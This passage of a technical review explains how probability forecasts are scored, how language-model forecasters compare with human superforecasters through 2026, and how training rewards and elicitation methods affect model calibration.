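# Eliciting and combining probability forecasts from language models: what research on human forecasters shows

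## Probability forecasts, how they are scored, and language models as forecasters

A probability forecast is a number that expresses how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a central bank cuts its rate in March. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and psychologists have long asked experts in politics and economics for them. This work produced methods for asking people for probabilities, rewarding honest answers, combining many forecasts into one, and correcting people who are habitually too confident or too cautious. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters, and people who build forecasting systems on them have adopted many of these methods. The methods may not carry over to models, since many of them depend on people knowing different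 things and making different mistakes, and the leading models have learned from largely the same text.

Most of the research uses binary questions, which are questions about the future that will be settled as yes or no by criteria written in advance. For example, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file registration papers for a stock-market listing before March 15. The criteria for a question like that need to cover details such as whether a confidential draft counts, because a forecast can be tested only if people can later agree on what happened.

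### Scoring a forecast

On the eve of the November 2026 US elections, forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, gave Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate an 85% chance of winning. The price on Polymarket, a betting market, implied 74%. The candidate won, and Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the two sets of forecasts by their Brier scores.

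The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. For Ohio, the 85% forecast earns (1 − 0.85)² = 0.0225 and the 74% price earns 0.0676. Had the candidate lost, the 85% forecast would have cost (0 − 0.85)² = 0.7225. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which makes that figure a handy mark for zero skill. (Some older papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every number.)

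The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the Ohio forecast scores ln 0.85 = −0.16, and it would have scored ln 0.15 = −1.90 if the candidate had lost. The best possible score is zero. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the candidate had lost, raising the forecast from 85% to 99% would have increased the Brier penalty by about a third, from 0.72 to 0.98, but more than doubled the log penalty, from 1.90 to 4.61. A forecast of 100% for something that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

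Over 16 Senate races, Good Judgment's forecasters had an average score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101. Alaska was still too close to call, but the order was the same whichever candidate won there. About two-fifths of the gap came from Iowa, where Good Judgment's forecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%, both close to even odds. Sixteen races on a single night also tend to swing together. Differences of one or two hundredths between good forecasters are normal in this field, and it takes many questions to distinguish them from luck.

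### Calibration and discrimination

A good score can come from two separate skills. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. (Older papers call it "resolution", a word that forecasting platforms now use for the settling of a question.)

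If 40 of 100 questions end in yes, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. But these forecasts don't distinguish one question from another, and their Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. A second forecaster splits the same questions into two halves and says 70% for the first half, where 35 of 50 events happen, and 10% for the second, where 5 of 50 do. This forecaster is also calibrated, but scores 0.15. A third forecaster splits the questions the same way but is overconfident, saying 90% instead of 70% for the first half, and scores 0.17.

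These numbers follow from a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. The Brier score equals the base-rate forecaster's score, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for miscalibration. For the overconfident forecaster, that gives 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.17. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can estimate the miscalibration term and correct for it with a formula, but such a formula can't supply discrimination, which requires knowing something about the individual questions.

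### Log odds

Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract because a ten-point rise from 89% to 99% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 60%. Statisticians therefore often work in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.

| Probability | Odds (yes : no) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 : 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 : 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
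| 75% | 3 : 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 : 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 : 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 : 1 | 6.91 |

On the log-odds scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. A forecaster at 50% who receives a report nine times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no should raise the log odds by 2.20, which takes the probability to 90%. A second report of the same strength from an unconnected source adds another 2.20 and takes the probability to nearly 99%. But if the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 90%. Much of the difficulty in combining forecasts is in knowing whether they rest on independent evidence or repeat the same evidence.

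### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts were barely more accurate than random guessing. Tetlock followed this work with the Good Judgment Project, which he ran with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore from 2011 to 2015. The project was an entry in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran for university teams. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for several hundred geopolitical questions. The project won by so much that IARPA dropped the competing teams after two years.

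The organizers randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to measure what improved accuracy. A training module of about an hour, on topics such as base rates and common biases, made people more accurate. So did working in teams, a finding that Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still relies on heavily. Selecting the best forecasters also helped. Each year the organizers took roughly the top 2%, named them superforecasters and put them to work together, and most of them continued to forecast well. The project's statisticians gave more weight to people with better records and to more recent forecasts, instead of taking a plain average. They then extremized the result, meaning they moved it closer to 0% or 100%, on the theory that the average forecast of many partly informed people is less extreme than their combined evidence warrants.

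### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. Its knowledge comes from training text, which includes little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Without help, a model with a January cutoff has to forecast an October election like someone who has read no news for nine months. Developers therefore attach a search tool, which finds recent articles and gives the model their text, or a summary of it, along with the question.

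Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives to its own forecasting programs, or bots, and they show that the core of such a program can be simple. The model receives the question, some background, the criteria for settling it, a news summary and today's date. The instructions tell it to act as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before answering, it must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes. The instructions then remind it that the world mostly changes slowly. The model ends its answer with its forecast as a percentage.

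That percentage is the model's stated probability. It can differ from the token probability, which is the probability that the model's output layer gives to a word such as "yes". The stated probability can also change from one draw (one run of one model on a question) to the next. The program picks words partly at random, so each draw can follow a different line of reasoning, and three draws on the same question with the same articles might end at 55%, 62% and 70%. Live searches add more variation. A single number from a model is a sample, so most serious systems take several and combine them.

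*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early version of this design. A model wrote search queries, the system fetched news articles, and the model discarded the irrelevant ones and summarized the rest. The system then collected several reasoned forecasts, some of them from a version of GPT-4 trained further on its own more successful reasoning. The final answer was a trimmed average of these forecasts, which discounts outliers. The researchers tested the system on 914 questions that opened after the models' training cutoffs, which guards against contamination, meaning knowledge of the outcome that reaches a model through its training data or its search results during a test. The system's Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined human forecasts on the platforms that had posed the questions. GPT-4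 without search scored about 0.208.

The method has held up better than the reported results. Cassi AI's system, which led the ForecastBench tournament leaderboard in July 2026, also generates search queries, filters what it retrieves and pools several models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Another model then reads the reasoning and writes the final forecast.

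### Where models stood at the end of 2026

Metaculus has run the cleanest comparison of human and bot forecasters, because both answer the same questions in the same season. One team consists of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and the other of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. On a binary question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. The scoring is based on the log score. A score of −20 for the bot team means that the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened.

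| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.) For a year the bots made no visible progress against the Pros, as Metaculus acknowledged at the time. Then most of the gap disappeared. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus warned against calling this a tie because the data, though insufficient to separate the teams, were also compatible with a Pro lead of nearly five points. The summer result was closer still (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). It can fairly be called a statistical tie, meaning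 that no difference was detectable, which does not prove the teams equal.

The humans did better in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer, so part of the bots' strength comes from combining them. The best spring bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while groups of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding more bots did not keep improving the score. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

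The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to both humans and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the platform's own basic bots placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that fall. Specialist companies have done better. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won for the first time in the summer edition, which ended in September. A Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so first place depends heavily on luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the number of machines near the top. In late August they held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De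 Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written only a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the third main source of evidence and the most disputed. It mixes questions from prediction platforms ("market questions") with questions it generates automatically from databases ("dataset questions"), and Epoch AI notes that nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer. Results appear on a Brier Index from 0 to 100, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. He remarks that ordinary people and these plain models are both much closer to 50 than to 100. This is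 partly an effect of the scale. An index of 62.8 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.14, which is not far from halfway between 0.25 (always saying 50%) and zero (perfect foresight), and 68.9 corresponds to about 0.10. The plain models' shortfall may also be temporary, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts them only about six months behind the specialized systems.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Its evidence was that tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, the latter meaning that a shortfall as large as the one observed would occur about one time in seven even if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank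 above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Good Judgment objected at once. The superforecasters' forecasts date from July 2024, and the AI systems are answering different questions two years later. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute concedes that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update in teams. Good Judgment also questions whether the leading systems forecast at all or mostly repeat the market prices they are shown.

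Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the answer, and it cited the benchmark earlier in the year when the results favored superforecasters. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported them ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, using the same 2024 baseline. The company's objection is still valid within limits, because two-year-old forecasts from people working alone cannot show that machines equal superforecasters at their best.

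It cannot support the claim that humans still have a large lead. *Not So Fast* praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh, and pointed out that the Pros had won every season there by a wide margin, based on results up to mid-2025. The spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), came out on September 2, and the summer one in December. On the evidence that Good Judgment itself preferred, the margin had shrunk to almost nothing, at least for questions that settle within a few months. Nobody has properly tested whether the same holds for teams of superforecasters who argue and update over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute scheduled a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and was still collecting human forecasts when Harford wrote in mid-October. Good Judgment expects little from the exercise if the superforecasters again work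 the way they did in 2024.

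## Scoring rules as a reason to report honestly

Forecasters have reasons to shade their probabilities: a bold number sounds expert, and a cautious one is easier to defend afterwards. A proper scoring rule makes shading costly for anyone who cares about the expected score. The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Let q be the probability that a forecaster believes and p the probability that the forecaster reports. The expected score is

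q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q.

The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (q − p)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is highest at p = q.

Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, looks just as natural but is improper. Its expected value is q + (1 − 2q)p, a straight line in p, so the best report is always one of the extremes (unless q is exactly 50%). Here is what a forecaster who believes 70% can expect from four different reports:

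| Report | Absolute error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Under absolute error, this forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950, partly out of concern that forecasters would game whatever system their employers used to grade them. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage treated scoring as a general method for eliciting beliefs, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery wrote the standard modern account in 2007. There are infinitely many proper rules, and all of them can be built from a bowl-shaped curve that gives an honest forecaster's expected score for each belief from 0 to 1. The tangent to the curve at p sets the score for reporting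 p, which is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. The curve never falls below its tangents, so no false report has a higher expected score than an honest one. The curve −q(1 − q), where q is the forecaster's belief, gives the Brier score with its sign reversed.

### Payments, tests and rewards

People respond to incentives, whether money or reputation. Suppose a client pays a forecaster $100 times one minus the Brier score. If the forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% earns $79 on average, reporting 80% earns $78, and reporting 100% earns $70. The incentive against small misreports is weak because the expected loss grows with the square of the misreport's size. An analyst whose employer likes confident reports may gladly give up $1 to report 80% instead of 70%.

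A scoring rule can also test existing forecasts, with no response needed from the forecaster. It should still be proper, since an improper rule would rank an exaggerator above an honest forecaster with the same information. Practical adjustments can weaken this property. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of models with a log score and moved any forecast outside the range from 5% to 95% to the nearer limit. This prevents a single confident miss from receiving an infinite penalty, but it gives a forecast of 1% the same score as a forecast of 5%.

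A scoring rule is less clearly useful when a model only reads about it in a prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, and nothing happens to the model when the question is resolved. Mentioning the rule can affect the forecast only as part of the prompt's text, perhaps by steering the model toward the way careful forecasters write. Experiments with prompts that mention the scoring rule or promise a tip have found no reliable gain. A model already trained under a proper scoring rule might respond to a mention of one, but any benefit would then be due to the training.

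Training is the closest thing a model has to payment. In reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, developers collect questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff and supply only information from before a chosen forecast date. The model writes several answers to each question. A program scores them against the outcome and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. The scores change future forecasts whether or not the model has anything like a wish to score well.

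### What training on outcomes has achieved

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on 10,000 questions from Polymarket. The prompts contained news headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass taught it the outcomes. In a further experiment, the researchers added 100,000 questions generated by a language model from sources such as news articles.

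| Forecaster | Brier score on 1,265 later questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups. The version trained on the market questions alone scored 0.199. Adding the generated questions and combining seven runs improved the score to 0.190, still much worse than the market's. The published figures don't separate the effects of these two changes.

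Much larger models gain as well. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b this way. The roughly 10,000 training questions asked whether some event would happen by a given date, and Mantic's research agents had gathered background on each one in advance. The reward was again based on the Brier score, but the test used Metaculus's baseline score, a log score rescaled so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to what happened rose from about 65% to 69%. The binary part of this tournament has only 113 questions by Aitchison and colleagues' count, so the lead over Gemini means little, though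 the gain from training is more substantial. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

A proper score rewards a model for reporting honestly on the evidence it has, even if that evidence is poor. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the loss from failing to find evidence that was available at the time, and the reporting gap is the loss from misjudging the evidence found. The researchers let the model search a dated news archive during training, so that the reward could shape its searches too, and had it forecast each event on several dates. With training, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, and spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. When the researchers swapped the evidence gathered by the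 trained and untrained models, they found that training had narrowed both gaps.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let their model search during training, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, which they present as a win over every frontier model tested. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.250, and much worse than the market's own price, hidden from the models, which scored 0.189. The researchers had made the questions hard by keeping only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%. Training clearly improved calibration, with the error falling from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions that the model answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

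All these projects used past questions and had to filter out leaked outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training with the same reward on live questions, whose answers nobody knows yet, and reports better forecasts after eight days.

### Rewarding an answer together with its confidence

Many questions, such as who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine, have no fixed list of answers. For these, a model can give its best guess and the probability that the guess is right. Ordinary training for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it does not penalize guessing, and the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Scoring only the confidence would be worse, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

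Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adding the two rewards solves both problems. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p². The best policy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly. The proof requires a bounded scoring rule. With the log score in place of the Brier score, a model that honestly reported 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

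The method was tested on questions that required combining several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while training on the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On other kinds of questions, the first model's calibration error was 0.46 and the second's was 0.21. The questions had known answers, so the only uncertainty was the model's own.

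Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, applied the idea to future events, using about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. They found a weakness in the reward used by Damani and colleagues. A guess with a 10% chance of being right receives only 0.1² = 0.01 on average, hardly more than declining to guess. After training on this reward, the model answered "Unknown" with a stated confidence near zero in about 40% of samples. The researchers then added a second point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so reporting confidence honestly still maximizes the expected reward. Their final model, with 8 billion parameters, outscored gpt-oss-120b on 302 open-ended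 questions but did clearly worse on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

### How a proper score can still train badly

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but each training question has only one outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and the model has to learn that 70% is a better forecast than 75%. The expected difference in Brier score is 0.0025, while the difference on a single question is either 0.0275 in favor of the wrong forecast or 0.0725 in favor of the right one. It takes about 1,300 such questions for the average difference to be two standard errors above zero. Market prices are less random than outcomes, and the blogger ivy0 found in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* that training a model to predict them was steadier. But a model that learns to match the market also learns its mistakes, and ivy0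 later switched to real outcomes because of the limits and biases of prices.

Rare events are harder still. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is about a 37% chance that none of them happens, and then a forecast of 0% gets the best score. The expected Brier score for forecasting 0% is only 0.0001 worse than for forecasting 1%, so training with it does little to help a model distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. The log score penalizes a forecast of 0% much more, but its rare, enormous losses make training erratic. Mantic chose the Brier score because training was more stable with it, and suggested that this was because the score is bounded.

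In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of rule matters. They trained gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, each time with a different proper reward, and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
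| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), most sensitive at low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), most sensitive near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 |

The spherical score is another bounded proper rule. All five rewards have the same ideal forecast, but they differ in how steeply they penalize errors in each part of the scale, and when training is limited this evidently affects the results. The reward that concentrates on the middle of the scale did worst. The differences among the other four are small, and each rule had only one training run. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the differences in accuracy changed with the seed. A statistical model of the errors showed a more stable difference, with more information in the Brier-trained forecasts and less random noise in the log-trained ones.

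The most damaging fault researchers have found is in the training algorithm. A popular method called GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group of answers to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division undermines a proper score's incentive to report honestly, though it is harmless for many other purposes. Suppose an event has a true probability of 75%, and half of the model's answers say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the 90% answers score 0.04 above the group average. If it doesn't, they score 0.16 below. The expected advantage of saying 90% is 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.16 = −0.01, so training would correctly move the model toward 70%. After the division, both gaps equal 1, and the expected advantage becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, so training moves the model toward 90% instead.

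Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated this effect in a simulation with 20 kinds of events. Standard GRPO gave the lowest available probability to every kind with a true rate below half and the highest to the rest. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when they omitted the division. A language model that predicted the results of gene experiments behaved the same way, with an error of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy, counted as being on the right side of 50%, was nearly identical in all cases, so it did not reveal the miscalibration.

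Ye and colleagues derived a general formula for the effect of this division in large groups. The effective target for each outcome becomes its probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the targets add up to one. In the example above, the effective target is 92% instead of 75%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between answers.

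The same fault appeared on real forecasting questions in the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. In one answer, the model described it as very unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" twenty times at a press event, but gave a probability of exactly zero. Without the division, however, some answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for this. Mantic, Chandak and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all omit the division, which leaves less overconfidence to correct after training.

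### Prizes for rank

When a group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference in score into a win and a loss of fixed size. Tournaments that reward the top places likewise reward human forecasters for their rank, not for how much better they scored.

A contest that gives the whole prize to the best total Brier score can reward exaggeration. Suppose 50 entrants forecast ten unrelated events, each of which they correctly believe to be 80% likely, and a draw breaks ties. If all the entrants report 80%, each has a 2% chance of winning. If one entrant reports 90% for every event instead, that entrant's expected average score gets slightly worse, from 0.16 to 0.17. But the entrant beats all the others whenever at most one of the ten events fails to happen, which has a probability of 38%, so exaggerating makes winning about nineteen times as likely. Once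 others see this, they have reason to exaggerate too, or to report less than 80%.

The advantage is smaller in real contests, where entrants disagree, but it has the same cause. Finishing second pays no better than finishing last, so a forecaster gains from taking risks even if they lower the forecaster's average score. Organizers can avoid this by paying in proportion to the score. If they want a single winner, they can hold a lottery in which each entrant's chance of winning rises linearly with the margin over the others' average score.

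Training a bot on a Brier or log reward creates no incentive to gamble against other entrants, but a developer who wants a prize can introduce one when choosing which version to submit. The incentive to report honestly is preserved if the developer chooses the version with the best average score on past questions, but not if they choose the one that would most often have finished first. The second approach could improve the chance of winning a contest as short and crowded as the Metaculus Cup. Imitating past winners could unintentionally have a similar effect, since the top bot among many equally informed ones is likely to be one whose overconfident forecasts happened to come true.

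The training studies all report average scores, so they don't show whether developers do this. Metaculus's comparison of its bot team with the Pros is less exposed to the problem, because Metaculus averages over all the shared questions and selects the bots using a separate set.

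## Ways to get a probability out of a model

A scoring rule requires a number, and there are several ways to get one from a language model for the same question. A program can ask the model to state a probability, compare the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", or sample the model repeatedly and use the share of yes answers. It can also ask the model what each piece of evidence implies and compute a forecast from the replies with Bayes' rule.

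Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. A search has found four articles: a report of unexpectedly low inflation, a speech in which the bank's governor urges patience, a survey in which most economists expect a cut, and a news story about that survey. The figures below are invented, but one model could produce all of them.

| Method | What happens | Chance of a cut |
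|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The model reads the articles, reasons and writes a percentage | 35% |
| Token probability | The model must answer in one word; the output layer gives 0.14 to "yes" and 0.80 to "no", and 0.14/(0.14 + 0.80) = 0.15 | 15% |
| Share of draws | The model reasons and then answers yes or no, 20 times; one draw ends in yes | 5% |
| Posterior from likelihoods | The model judges each article separately, and a formula combines the judgments | 59% |

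The share of draws that answer yes is low because a run that puts the chance at 35% still answers no. A thousand draws would not help, since the share measures how consistently the model reaches the same verdict. Averaging the percentages from 20 runs is a different method and would give something near 35%. If the model answers in one word without reasoning, the share of draws is an estimate of the token probability. If the model reasons first, the token probability depends on when the program reads it. Once the model has written three paragraphs against a cut, nearly all the probability goes to "no", because that is the likely continuation of such a text.

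The posterior starts from a base rate. If the bank cuts at one meeting in five, the starting odds of a cut are 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this example, the formula treats strong support as evidence that is 5.7 times as likely to appear if a cut is coming as if one is not. The inflation report and the survey each multiply the odds by 5.7, and the speech divides them by 5.7, which leaves odds of 1.4, or a probability of 59%. The news story adds nothing, because it repeats the survey. A program that counted the story as separate evidence would multiply by 5.7 again and get 89%.

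### Confidence in an answer

Most tests of these methods use trivia or exam questions, where the model gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. On a yes-or-no question about the future, this confidence is simple to convert into a probability for the event, since "no" with 65% confidence means a 35% chance of yes. But the two numbers are easy to confuse. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a measure that averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's answer. A firm "no" gets a high value on this measure, although it implies a low probability for the event.

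*Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) scores a model's confidence against a target derived from Metaculus's human forecasts. The formula turns a crowd forecast of 90% for the actual outcome into a target of 0.70, and 100% into 0.73, so a model that matched the crowd's probability exactly would lose points. A third quantity is confidence in the probability itself, which *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) elicits after the forecast. For example, someone can be sure that a coin has a 50% chance of heads but very unsure about giving 50% to a candidate in an obscure election.

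The share of draws is also easy to misread. If a model asked to name a country answers "France" a fifth of the time, the 20% describes its answers and is not the probability of any event. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) makes this distinction in discussing earlier work on calibration. Results from trivia carry over only partly to forecasting, because a trivia question has a known answer that a better-informed model could be certain of, while some uncertainty about next year's election would remain however much information the model had.

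### Stated against token probabilities

Early evidence favored token probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters trained only to predict text. When the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, the largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities, but replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

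A further stage of training rewards chatbots for giving answers that people prefer. This concentrates probability on the favored answer, and Kadavath and colleagues found that it left the token probabilities badly overconfident. Raising the model's temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests. For a yes-or-no question, this means dividing the log odds by 2.5, so a token probability of 99% becomes 86%.

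Another remedy is to ask the model for its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other chatbots for an answer and the probability that it was right. The companies did not release token probabilities for most of these models, so the researchers estimated them from how often an answer came up in ten draws per question. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, against 0.140 for the estimate from draws. Stated confidence was not better in every respect, however. After a correction for overconfidence, GPT-4's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.084 on the trivia questions, slightly worse than the 0.077 from repeated draws.

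Newer work makes it harder to say whether token probabilities or stated confidence works better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured each answer's token probability, varying only the text that preceded the answer. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher token probability 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. Stated confidence was higher for the right answer 70% of the time, so which method does better depends on the preceding text, which many studies don't report.

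Those were ordinary chat models of modest size. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three small models trained to reason at length and found that on mathematics problems they almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers also got high values.

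The researchers then trained one of the models with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence estimates. Calibration improved, but the model got no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On a harder test its accuracy was 39% lower than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 10% lower. They explain that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values the model tries. A model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no signal that 30% would have been better. Showing the model examples across the whole range of confidence before this training improved both calibration and discrimination.

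*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.186 on actual forecasts for a system built on GPT-4o's token probabilities, 19% better than plain GPT-4o. Token probabilities evidently contain useful information about the future. Most forecasting systems still use stated probabilities, because any model can supply them and they come after the model's reasoning instead of replacing it.

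### LEAP

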